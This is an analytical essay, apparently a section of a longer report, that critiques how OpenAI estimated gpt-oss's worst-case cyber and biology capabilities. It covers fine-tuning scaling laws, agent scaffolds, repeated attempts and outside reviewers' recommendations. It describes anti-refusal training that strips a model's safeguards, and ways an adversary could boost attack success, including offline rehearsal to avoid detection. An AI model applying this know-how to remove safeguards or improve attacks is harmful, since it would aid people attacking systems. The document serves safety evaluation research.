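If a filtered model improves little after brief fine-tuning, an evaluator has learned mainly that the model learns slowly. This applies to gpt-oss because OpenAI also filtered its pretraining data. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is limited, though, because the models in that study were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b and were tested on factual knowledge with fixed-answer questions. The filtered models could also use information that the researchers put in the prompt, so a gap in the training data matters less to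 an adversary who already has the relevant documents.

### The comparison with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general benchmarks, because OpenAI had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut the amount of biology in several of gpt-oss's pretraining datasets by about half, but had not done the same for o4-mini. If the cut had limited gpt-oss's biology ability, o4-mini should have done better on biology than its general ability would predict. The researchers gave both models the same anti-refusal training and found no such advantage. They cautiously concluded that an adversary might not get quick gains by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology.

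Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini does not isolate the effect of the missing biology data. The models could also differ in size, other data and training, and any of those differences could have offset that effect. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of identical design on different data.

Halving the amount of biology data is also much milder than removing the hazardous parts. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss, but it reused the hazardous-material filter from GPT-4o, an earlier model, and o4-mini's training data may have gone through the same filter. If so, the comparison could not have detected any effect of the filter. It also measured what the two models knew after anti-refusal training, not how quickly either would learn from new material. The finding offers some reassurance about the halved data, but very little about an adversary who restores the filtered material.

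### Extrapolating from 264 tasks

Researchers often summarise the effect of more data with a scaling law, a formula fitted to results at several sizes. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* is one of the works that use such a law for fine-tuning. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives it in a form equivalent to

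L(D) ≈ A·D^(−β) + E

Here D is the amount of training data and L is the model's error on new examples. E is the part of the error that remains however much data of this kind is used for training. The rest, A·D^(−β), is the reducible error, where A sets its size and β sets how fast it falls as D grows. Under this law, the error falls quickly at first and then gradually levels off.

If an evaluator goes from 264 training tasks to 2,640, the reducible error is multiplied by 10^(−β), regardless of A. It falls by about 21% if β is 0.1 and by about 50% if β is 0.3. These exponents are illustrative, and nobody has published one for gpt-oss on security challenges. An evaluator can't simply borrow one from another study, because β depends on both the model and the task, as *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) notes.

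The difference could affect a release decision. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 20 tasks out of 100 after training on 264. Of its 80 failures, 30 would remain with any amount of similar data, and more data could fix the other 50. If those 50 failures follow the same law as the error, which is a simplification, then with ten times the data the model would solve about 30 tasks if β is 0.1 and about 45 if β is 0.3. With a threshold score of 40, the decision would depend on the value of β, which the evaluator has not measured.

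Measuring it is hard. In the same example, doubling the training set from 132 tasks to 264 would have added about four solved tasks if β is 0.1 and about 12 if β is 0.3. An evaluator could probably detect a gain of 12, but could easily miss a gain of four because of noise. The evaluator might then report that the curve had levelled off and miss the remaining gain of ten tasks from a further tenfold increase.

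There is also a more awkward possibility, which is that the curve is flat at first and becomes steeper later. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes two phases in fine-tuning. With little data, the error falls more slowly than the power law predicts, and only after a transition does the law hold. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* proposes a correction for this, which *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) explains as a "pre-learned data size". This is the amount of relevant data that pretraining has, in effect, already supplied. If we call it P, the reducible error is proportional to

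1 / (P + D^β)

When P is large compared with D^β, a little more data hardly changes the sum. With P = 10 and β = 0.3, again as an illustration, going from 26 tasks to 264 cuts the reducible error by about 17%. Going on to 2,640 cuts what remains by another 26%, and going on to 26,400 by another 34%, so each tenfold increase helps proportionally more than the one before. A capable model such as gpt-oss might well have a large P on security tasks, so a weak response to a few hundred of them could be what one should expect before the steeper part begins. It could equally mean that the model has nothing more to learn from that kind of task, and testing a single training size cannot show which explanation is right.

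These laws all describe supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI relied mainly on RL. In RL, it is less clear what D should count, because one challenge can yield hundreds of useful attempts, or none if the model always fails. Ten times as many challenges would provide less than ten times the useful training if the model never solved most of the new ones. The numbers above are best read as an illustration of the extrapolation's uncertainty, not as a forecast for gpt-oss.

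### Why coverage may matter more than count

A scaling law assumes that the extra data resembles the data already in the set. Ten times as many cryptography puzzles may reduce a model's errors on cryptography, but its errors on web applications could fall almost entirely within E, the part that more of the same data cannot fix. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* allows for this by giving each subject its own "effective dataset size", which reflects how much training on other subjects carries over. Where little carries over, a large dataset can contain very little data that is useful for a given subject.

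An experiment on viral DNA shows that the choice of fine-tuning data can make a large difference. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had kept its training data free of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. They fine-tuned it on some groups of viruses and tested how well it predicted the sequences of a related group that they had held back.

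In one experiment, researchers held back a single species and trained the model on 2,618 sequences from its close relatives. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. In another, they held back a whole genus (a group of related species) and trained on 8,111 sequences from the rest of the family. After 2,000 steps, the model had not improved significantly on the missing genus. The second run used about three times as many sequences and forty times as many steps, but achieved less because its training set contained no close relatives of the missing genus.

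The result was similar but weaker in a second family, where performance on the missing genus improved somewhat after 1,000 steps. Predicting a sequence is also very different from using it to design something, so Wei and colleagues provide better evidence about how training generalises than about danger.

Security skills can be just as specific. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to repair software, a task seemingly related to finding security flaws. It solved 12.7% of the security challenges, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%, so the repair training had apparently made it worse at them. After security training, the two models scored 26.3% and 27.9%.

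Missing skills matter especially in long operations, where one failure can stop everything. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them but only 10% of the time at the fifth. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack in 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%, of attempts. More practice on the four familiar stages might raise the success rate at each to 95%, but this would raise the overall rate to only about 8%. Raising the success rate at the weak stage to 50% instead would raise the overall rate to about 33%.

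In the password experiments, however, training in one subject also restored performance in others, so a narrow training set can have broad effects when the model already has the underlying skills. A strong general model such as gpt-oss may also transfer more from one kind of challenge to another than Qwen3 or Evo 2 did. But another 2,400 challenges with the same mixture as OpenAI's would still include no real-world zero-days. A few hundred tasks chosen to fill that gap would probably be a better test of how capable an adversary could make the model.

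## Experiments on scaffolding and repeated attempts

Besides small training sets, Wallace and colleagues name simple scaffolds as a limitation. An adversary could attach better software to gpt-oss and run the model repeatedly on the same problem. The measured effects of such changes vary enormously. In one experiment, a new scaffold took a model from failing nearly every task to succeeding at nearly every task, while in others a richer scaffold made no difference or lowered the score.

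### What a richer scaffold adds

In a basic tool loop, the model's only memory is the text of the attempt, which contains its reasoning, its commands and their output. A model can read only so much text at once (its context window), so in a long attempt the software eventually has to cut or summarise some of the text. The model also does every job itself, from planning the attempt to judging whether to continue.

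With persistent state, the software keeps a list of what the agent has found and tried outside the model's context window, and the model looks things up when it needs them. This helps an agent that forgets earlier findings or repeats failed steps. A specialised tool replaces a chain of low-level commands with one reliable operation, so the agent has fewer chances to make a mistake in carrying out a decision. Sub-agents are further copies of the model, each with a narrow job and a fresh context window. A planning agent can keep track of the overall goal while the sub-agents work through the details.

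Most of the failures that OpenAI saw in gpt-oss have a plausible remedy of this kind. The remedies in this table are inferences from how such software works, and OpenAI did not test them.

| Failure in gpt-oss | Addition that might help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging time limits, waiting on slow commands | Software that runs slow commands in the background and displays the time left | The model keeps choosing slow methods |
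| Errors in calling tools | Simpler tools, with automatic checks that return a clear error message | The call is valid but pointless |
| Abandoning promising approaches | A saved plan, or a second agent that reviews the decision | The reviewer is the same model and shares its poor judgement |
| Giving up early and guessing | A rule that keeps the attempt going | The model spends the extra time repeating itself |

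Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran into the last of these problems in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. When they removed a CTF-solving agent's option to give up, it often got stuck repeating the same command.

### The studies that OpenAI cited

Wallace and colleagues cite three studies, all first published before gpt-oss, as evidence that better scaffolds help. Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues argue for better tools in *Interactive Tools Substantially Assist LM Agents in Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2024). The other two studies concern how work is divided between agents.

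*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 agents on 14 real vulnerabilities in web software, all made public after the model's training data ended. It compared a baseline, a single agent with no description of the flaw, with a team of agents. The team had a planner that explored the site, a manager that assigned the work and six specialists, each with its own instructions and a few reference documents. In five attempts, the team exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once (about six of the 14), twice the baseline's rate (about three). It succeeded on 18% of single attempts, 4.3 times the baseline's rate.

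The researchers then removed parts of the team. Replacing the specialists with one general agent halved the five-attempt score, and removing the documents lowered it by a fifth, so part of the gain came from knowledge that people had collected for the agents. Keeping the specialists without a planner to coordinate them cut the score to about 7%, a sixth of its original level. The single agent scored about 21%, so adding agents without competent planning made performance worse.

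Zhu and colleagues also tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in the same scaffold, and neither exploited anything. They refused more often than GPT-4 did and often repeated the same wrong approach. Anti-refusal training would address the refusals but probably not the repetition. A model apparently needs a certain level of capability before this kind of scaffold helps. gpt-oss is newer and has had far more agentic training, so it may have reached that level, but these results don't show whether it has.

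*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain. The researchers built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with known vulnerabilities and no defenders. As a baseline, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and a prompt written with an expert. In five attempts at each network, it reached at least one of the critical machines or files on only three of the 40. With the Incalmo scaffold, the same model did so on 37. OpenAI had cited an earlier version of this study. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, models with the scaffold succeeded on nine of ten networks in that version.

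With Incalmo, the model does little except plan. It names a high-level task, software written by specialists carries it out, and other services keep a record of the network. Singer and colleagues tried ten models, including small ones such as GPT-4o mini, on a subset of ten networks, and each model succeeded on between six and nine. When the researchers removed the high-level tasks, no model succeeded on any network. Without access to the record-keeping services, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In a further test on three networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 handled all of the execution in place of the specialist software and succeeded on none.

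This scaffold repairs errors in carrying out commands by handing the work to conventional software, so it is debatable whether the resulting score belongs to the model. That question matters less for a release decision, because an adversary would use the model and the software together, and C*, the best score the adversary could reach, covers complete strategies. gpt-oss-120b does about as well as o4-mini on general benchmarks and probably plans better than GPT-4o mini, so a scaffold like Incalmo might well raise its score above zero on some network exercises. Whether it would do so on OpenAI's own ranges depends on how many of the necessary steps the specialist software covers.

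### Plain agents that did as well

Zhu and several of the same colleagues later tested their team design again, along with two other scaffolds, on *CVE-Bench* (2025), a new benchmark of web vulnerabilities. None of the three exploited more than 13% of the vulnerabilities without a description, or 25% with one. This does not refute the earlier result, because the researchers had changed the tasks and moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But the earlier result of 42% on 14 vulnerabilities was clearly a poor guide to how the design would do on others.

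*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, testing several scaffolds on the same 30 web challenges. With GPT-5, a basic loop solved 19 of them at least once in three attempts. The total stayed at 19 when a second agent was added to review each action, and when a planner was then added as well. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19, with one attempt at each challenge. The choice of model mattered much more, since the basic loop solved only nine challenges with the older GPT-4.1.

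The extra agents did make success more consistent. The basic loop succeeded in 45 of 90 attempts, and the version with a planner and reviewer succeeded in 53 of 90. The basic agent tended to lose focus and pursue plausible but irrelevant ideas, so it used more steps on the challenges it failed. A difference of eight attempts on 30 challenges could partly be luck, but the trend is plausible. OpenAI's CTF score for gpt-oss counts any success in 12 attempts, so a scaffold that turns occasional success into regular success would hardly change it, but would help an adversary who gets only one try.

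*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares scores on a benchmark of software faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 33.6% and 53.6% of them depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 fixed between 73.2% and 77.6%. With Opus 4.5, an agent of roughly 100 lines of code scored within a point of the most elaborate one. These results suggest that stronger models need less help from scaffolding. Anthropic's later experience with the emulated networks supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a minority of them with only standard tools.

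However, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted this pattern in advance but did not find it on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Changing the scaffold shifted Claude Opus's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. Using a team of agents helped Anthropic's models but not those from other companies.

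Part of the explanation may be how well a scaffold matches the habits a model learned in training. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher with Anthropic's own agent software than with the researchers' general scaffold, and two open-weight models scored 8.6% and 10.6% higher. Those figures come from only ten scenarios. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic's agent software lowered the same Claude model's score. The software encouraged the model to launch many sub-agents at once in an environment it did not understand, and their output filled its context window with irrelevant material. *ResearchGym* (2026) found little difference on AI research tasks, where two commercial agents hit much the same bottlenecks as the researchers' own agent.

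Testing with a single scaffold can miss tasks that a model can solve. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on 300 software faults, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold fixed 147, while the five together fixed 184. Some of the extra 37 must come from having five attempts instead of one, so a fair comparison would run the best scaffold five times. The combined result is still relevant because an adversary could try all five scaffolds.

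Scaffolding probably matters less for gpt-oss's CTF scores than for its scores of zero on the cyber ranges. A CTF is short enough for a capable model to keep track of, and OpenAI already allowed 12 attempts. The ranges are closer to Singer's networks, where a model can know what to do next and still fail to carry it out.

### A harness effect outside security

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It used two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The standard harness, used for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between turns and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with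 the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause two months earlier. The standard harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI fixed both problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same explanation.

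This result does not justify adding 37 points to gpt-oss's scores. Even for Astra, the gap varied with the reasoning setting. It was about 80 points at the low setting (17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other) and 36 points at the maximum setting. The repair also addressed a particular fault, lost memory, in games that depend on remembering what earlier moves revealed. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss interleaved its reasoning with its commands and their output in each attempt, so the scaffold probably did not have that fault.

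The little evidence about gpt-oss on this benchmark is less encouraging for elaborate scaffolds. ARC Prize (2026) described a contest entry built on its template for gpt-oss-120b, and the entry's best run had all of its extra components switched off. By contrast, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that control procedures written for ARC-AGI-3 helped GPT-5.6 Sol. One contest entry proves very little, but it is a reason to doubt that what helps a much stronger model will also help gpt-oss.

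### What OpenAI tried on gpt-oss

In biology, consensus, in which several copies of the model vote on each answer, did not raise the tacit-knowledge score or the troubleshooting score. Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 60% of the time on half of the questions and 40% on the rest. With 11 votes, it gets about 75% of the easier questions right and about 25% of the harder ones, so its average stays at 50%. The result is good evidence against voting, but little evidence about other uses of extra computing power.

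In cybersecurity, neither supervised fine-tuning nor a scaffold that chose among several candidate actions at each step added more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues say that repeated attempts also added no more than four points, which is hard to reconcile with their forecast that enough attempts would raise the score to 75%. They may have meant the limit to apply only at a fixed number of attempts.

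These tests mostly did not cover the scaffolds listed in the paper's limitations. The step-by-step selection resembled one of them, a judge that picks the best of several answers, but gpt-oss acted as its own judge. The terminal also already contained common security tools. Wallace and colleagues report no test of persistent state, sub-agents or a second model. The four-point ceiling therefore applies to drawing more samples from the same basic loop and is not evidence about the designs of Zhu or Singer.

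Choosing among several actions is also a poor remedy for these failures, because a model that misunderstands a time limit will probably misunderstand it in every action it proposes and when it judges them. A scaffold that tracked the time for the model would be a better test of OpenAI's explanation of the failures.

### Longer attempts and small budgets

A scaffold also limits how long an attempt can last, usually in steps or tokens, and a tight limit can hide a model's ability. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter coding model scored 39.6 when it had ten steps to navigate a codebase and write a missing piece of code. With 75 steps it scored 63.5, close to the 66.6 it scored without a scaffold, when it did not have to find the relevant file first. An evaluator who ran only the ten-step version would have concluded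 that the scaffold hurt performance.

On long security tasks, a larger computing budget can keep improving performance for much longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used during the attempt, with no observed plateau. This means that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same amount of progress. Two test environments are a small sample, and the trend has to stop when a model completes the whole attack, but failure at one budget is weak evidence that a model would also fail with a budget ten times as large.

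Wallace and colleagues plot gpt-oss's scores against the number of attempts, not the length of each attempt, so their results do not show whether longer attempts would have helped on the ranges. The failures they describe suggest that more time would help a model that loses time to slow commands, but not one that gives up before reaching the limit. An agent can also improve without a larger budget. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, its score tripled while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been.

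Wei and colleagues asked what an adversary could achieve with a small, fixed budget of eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, at a cost of less than $36. Their adversary had no expert help and no stronger model to learn from. The starting point was an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, in an existing CTF scaffold. It succeeded on 58% of single attempts at 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students. They compared five kinds of improvement:

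- making more attempts at each challenge
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign its own workflow

The best result was above 81%, more than 40% higher than the baseline. It came from rewriting the prompt, which takes only one extra step per failure and worked better than trying again with the same prompt. The comparison slightly favors the improved score, which allows several attempts, while the baseline counts only one. The challenges were also easy. Still, $36 is tiny compared with the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's assumed adversary, and an evaluator who reports only the baseline would badly understate what this model can do.

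In the training experiment, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 33 successful attempts. Five passes through this data improved its scores on new challenges, however many attempts it was allowed. After ten passes, the model did better on single attempts at the challenges it had trained on, but its attempts had become more alike, and it did worse when allowed many. In a worst-case evaluation, training that maximises single-attempt success can therefore lower the score an adversary would reach with a hundred attempts. OpenAI's RL could have had a similar effect on gpt-oss, in which case a less heavily trained version might score best with many attempts.

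Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and the length of each one until scores stop rising, and show that the scores have leveled off. Common practice is more arbitrary. By their count, Cybench, a challenge set, allowed three attempts, the British and American government institutes allowed ten when they tested OpenAI's o1, OpenAI allowed 12 for o3, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

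### OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts

OpenAI did not run gpt-oss until its score stopped rising, but it did estimate how far repeated attempts could take the model. The measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted their results on professional CTFs to the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance that all k of them fail would be (1 − p)^k, and α would equal 1. In practice, a model that fails once will often fail again in the same way. An α below 1 allows for this by treating k attempts as a smaller number of independent ones. From the fitted curve, Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%.

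They do not give their fitted values of p and α, but an example shows how sensitive such a forecast is. If p is 0.161, solving 75% of the challenges means cutting failures to 25%, so 0.839^(k^α) must equal 0.25. This requires k^α ≈ 7.9, equivalent to about eight independent attempts, so the actual number of attempts, k, is 7.9^(1/α).

| α | Score with 12 attempts | Attempts needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|
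| 1 (independent attempts) | 88% | 8 |
| 0.45 | 42% | 99 |
| 0.35 | 34% | 367 |

The last two rows differ by eight percentage points at 12 attempts, which is within the ordinary noise of a test like this, yet one forecast is almost four times the other. The published confidence intervals may understate that noise, because Wallace and colleagues calculated them by resampling attempts at the same challenges, which leaves out variation from the choice of challenges. Fitting a whole curve constrains α better than a single score would, but every point on the curve comes from the same set of attempts, so the points share the same errors.

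The choice of formula matters even more. Wei and colleagues use a different one, taken from earlier work on repeated sampling, in which pass@k is approximately exp(−c·k^(−b)), with positive constants b and c. If we choose b and c so that this curve also gives 16.1% for one attempt and 34% for 12, it takes more than 5,000 attempts to reach 75%. The two curves agree over the range that an evaluator with 12 attempts could check, but their forecasts of the number of attempts needed to reach 75% differ more than tenfold.

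Both formulas also assume that the score eventually approaches 100%. If 30% of the challenges need a skill that gpt-oss lacks, its score will never reach 75%, however many attempts it gets. The true figure could therefore be far above 367 as well as far below it.

The paper is not entirely consistent about how many attempts are needed. An appendix estimates 367 attempts for 75%, but according to a chart caption, reaching 50% would take hundreds. Under OpenAI's formula, if α is no greater than 1 and 75% takes 367 attempts, then 50% takes at most 184. With α at 0.35, it would take about 51. The estimate of 367 is best treated as a rough indication that a few more attempts would not be enough.

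### When an adversary can keep trying

Repeated attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one worked. In cybersecurity, an attacker usually can, because a successful attempt gains access or finds the hidden string. In biology, a novice with 367 different answers to a laboratory problem has no quick way to identify the correct one, and testing them all could take years. For this reason, OpenAI used voting for biology and pass@k for CTFs, and many attempts do less to close the elicitation gap in biology.

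Cost is rarely the obstacle to repeated attempts in cybersecurity. Bouchari and colleagues paid an average of $0.90 for each run of their basic GPT-5 agent. At that price, 367 attempts at one challenge would cost about $330, which many criminals could afford and which would be insignificant to an adversary with millions of dollars.

The attacker's ability to start again after a failure matters more. Someone searching a copy of open-source software for flaws can reset it as often as they like without anyone else noticing. Wallace and colleagues accept that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group in this position. On a live system, a failed attempt can lock an account or alert the defenders. If each attempt carried an independent 2% risk of detection, an attacker would have a 78% chance of making 12 attempts unnoticed, a 14% chance of making 99 and less than a 0.1% chance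 of making 367. Wallace and colleagues reasonably expect the risk of detection to deter anyone who needs to stay hidden.

However, the boundary between the two situations is not fixed. Wei and colleagues point out that an adversary may be able to imitate a target offline, improve the agent there and then attack the real system once. The attacker's trial and error would go unobserved, and the most relevant score would be the improved agent's success rate on a single attempt. OpenAI's main CTF score does not measure that rate. Planners and reviewers did not increase the number of challenges solved in Bouchari's experiment, but they might still be useful in this kind of attack.

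## Outside reviews of the gpt-oss method

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to criticise its method, because the company had left many data sources and scaffolds untried and an outside expert can sometimes tell which omissions matter. Kang, a computer scientist, knew the evidence on scaffolds well because he had co-written the study of GPT-4 agent teams and the CVE-Bench paper.

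Expert review can improve an evaluation, but it does not measure the elicitation gap. When a reviewer proposes a new strategy, nobody knows whether, or by how much, it would raise the score until someone runs it. Silence is even harder to interpret, because reviewers may consider the method thorough or may have lacked the time, information or permission to ask for more.

### What the reviewers could see and recommend

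According to the model card, OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and scaffolds, and benchmark results for an o4-mini that had already undergone MFT. The reviewers also had an hour to question the paper's authors. METR adds that it received transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini's evaluations, and that OpenAI then ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of the advice.

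This timing gave the reviewers a chance to change the experiment. However, OpenAI initially shared results only for o4-mini, so the reviewers could not base their advice on gpt-oss's failures, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning promising approaches. o4-mini is about as capable as gpt-oss on general benchmarks, and its transcripts may have contained similar mistakes.

OpenAI also restricted what the reviewers could propose. According to METR, a recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and suggest either better elicitation or additional tests. OpenAI also had to be able to implement it within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A company preparing a release has good reason to ask for practical advice, but this deadline, which an adversary would not face, severely limited advice about training data. Commissioning several hundred realistic tasks from security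 specialists would probably take longer. A reviewer who thought 264 security challenges were far too few might therefore have been unable to say so under these rules.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which appeared on 23 October 2025, 11 weeks after the release. METR reports that the approval process changed none of its conclusions. However, OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the early draft and the published paper, saying that drafts are confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's criteria for High capability, also the subject of METR's main remaining objection. Because METR disclosed the edit, there is little reason to distrust the rest of its account, but readers cannot see what changed between the two versions of the paper.

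### How many recommendations OpenAI followed

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled high urgency. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them high urgency. METR writes that OpenAI claims to have incorporated nine of the 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
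|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluation | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR classes one further item, its request for clear High criteria, as partly addressed. Counting it would bring the total to nine, which may explain the difference.

Another mismatch is harder to explain. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, including six of the 12 high-urgency ones, then SecureBio and Kang made only five recommendations in total but six high-urgency ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or used different urgency labels, but neither organisation explains how it counted.

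The counts are a poor measure of thoroughness because clarifying a sentence counts as much as adding a new training set. METR made six high-urgency recommendations to OpenAI, and only two were to try something that might raise the model's scores. One was to use training data closer to ProtocolQA, the test of errors in laboratory procedures, and the other was to plot how scores change with more computing power at test time. The other four were to check a benchmark, report refusals separately, state OpenAI's assumptions about adversaries and explain its criteria.

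OpenAI explains why it declined three high-urgency recommendations but does not describe the other eight it did not act on. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out two of the six additional evaluations METR proposed. METR does not describe the other four, so outsiders cannot judge how much their absence matters.

### Advice on training data

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because o3 had already exceeded expert baselines on the other three biology tests OpenAI used at the time. A model's performance on ProtocolQA might therefore decide whether it counted as High. METR recommended fine-tuning on similar material, and OpenAI added the exercises in which o3 had inserted errors into laboratory procedures.

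Even with these exercises, all the biology training together raised the ProtocolQA score by only 2.6 points, leaving gpt-oss far below the experts. This result is especially useful because the developer was addressing a specific weakness that an expert had identified. But Wallace and colleagues report one combined result for all the biology data, so the effect of the new exercises is unknown. Specialists might also have written better exercises than o3 did. o3 can plant an error without being able to diagnose every error itself, but a scientist with laboratory experience would probably know more of the mistakes that people actually make.

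OpenAI writes in the model card that it tested the additional data "to confirm no harmful uplift", where uplift means the extra help a model gives. This is an odd aim for an evaluator playing an adversary, who should be trying to produce uplift. The phrase may just be loose wording, and the training itself did reward the model for finding errors.

Other advice improved the measurement without making the model more capable. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It also built TroubleshootingBench to reduce the chance that a model had already seen the answers. Such corrections can raise or lower the measured score. They make C, the best score among the tested strategies, more trustworthy, but they provide no information about strategies that weren't tested.

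None of the changes OpenAI lists enlarged the cybersecurity training set. In response to one recommendation, the researchers checked their training settings with colleagues and changed them where necessary. This could help the model learn more from the same data, but it could not supply the missing examples of real-world zero-days.

### Advice on scaffolding

In response to advice on scaffolds, OpenAI tested choosing among several candidate actions at each step, which added little to gpt-oss's CTF scores. It also published the plots that METR had requested, though METR credits it with providing them for only one evaluation, a multiple-choice biology test with voting among several answers. OpenAI's paper also plots the effect of repeated attempts at CTFs. The biology test, which OpenAI calls "Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is separate from TroubleshootingBench, so its flat voting curve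 is not direct evidence about TroubleshootingBench or ProtocolQA.

One of the high-urgency recommendations OpenAI declined was to apply best-of-N scaffolding to all its evaluations. In best-of-N, a model produces N complete answers and a judge, usually also a model, picks one. OpenAI replied that it had done some scaffolding experiments elsewhere and expected limited further gains from full reruns.

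For cybersecurity, this is a good reason. A judge can only pick a successful attempt if there is one, so

best-of-N score ≤ pass@N

for the same set of attempts. OpenAI already reports pass@12 on CTFs, and a judge choosing among those 12 attempts could not raise that score. On the cyber ranges, where every unaided attempt failed, it would have had nothing to choose.

The reason is much weaker for biology, where a judge can pick a right answer even when a wrong one is more common. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting will usually return the wrong answer, but there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent attempts is right. A judge that picked a right answer half the time when one was available would raise the success rate from 30% to 47%.

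Real gains could be much smaller, because a model that cannot diagnose a failed experiment may not recognise a correct diagnosis either. Still, fine-tuned gpt-oss was only about six questions short of OpenAI's indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench. The two troubleshooting tests contain 160 questions in total, and generating several answers to each would probably have taken little compute compared with the training. OpenAI published no best-of-N results for either test, although its case in biology depended on the two tests.

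OpenAI's own caveats also make the refusal look too confident. Wallace and colleagues list best-of-N with a judge among the methods that might have improved performance. OpenAI also warned in the model card that better scaffolding could substantially raise CTF scores. That warning is easier to reconcile with the refusal, because the gain could come from scaffolds other than best-of-N. But OpenAI classed the recommendation as one about "higher-quality agent scaffolding", and its experiments had not covered persistent state or sub-agents, so they were a weak basis for expecting little from better scaffolds in general.

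### The dispute over the High criteria

A reviewer also needs to know what result would change the developer's decision. METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, including which expert baselines it would have to exceed, and to explain the reasons for them. OpenAI answered that it uses a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper's publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, their justification or the procedure for registering them.

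Pre-registration means fixing a criterion before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit them. It reassures outsiders only if they can check what the developer fixed and when. OpenAI publishes some figures, including the 36.4% indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. But it built that benchmark during the study, and without the registration procedure, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the threshold before seeing any model's score. Neither METR nor OpenAI suggests that the threshold was changed.

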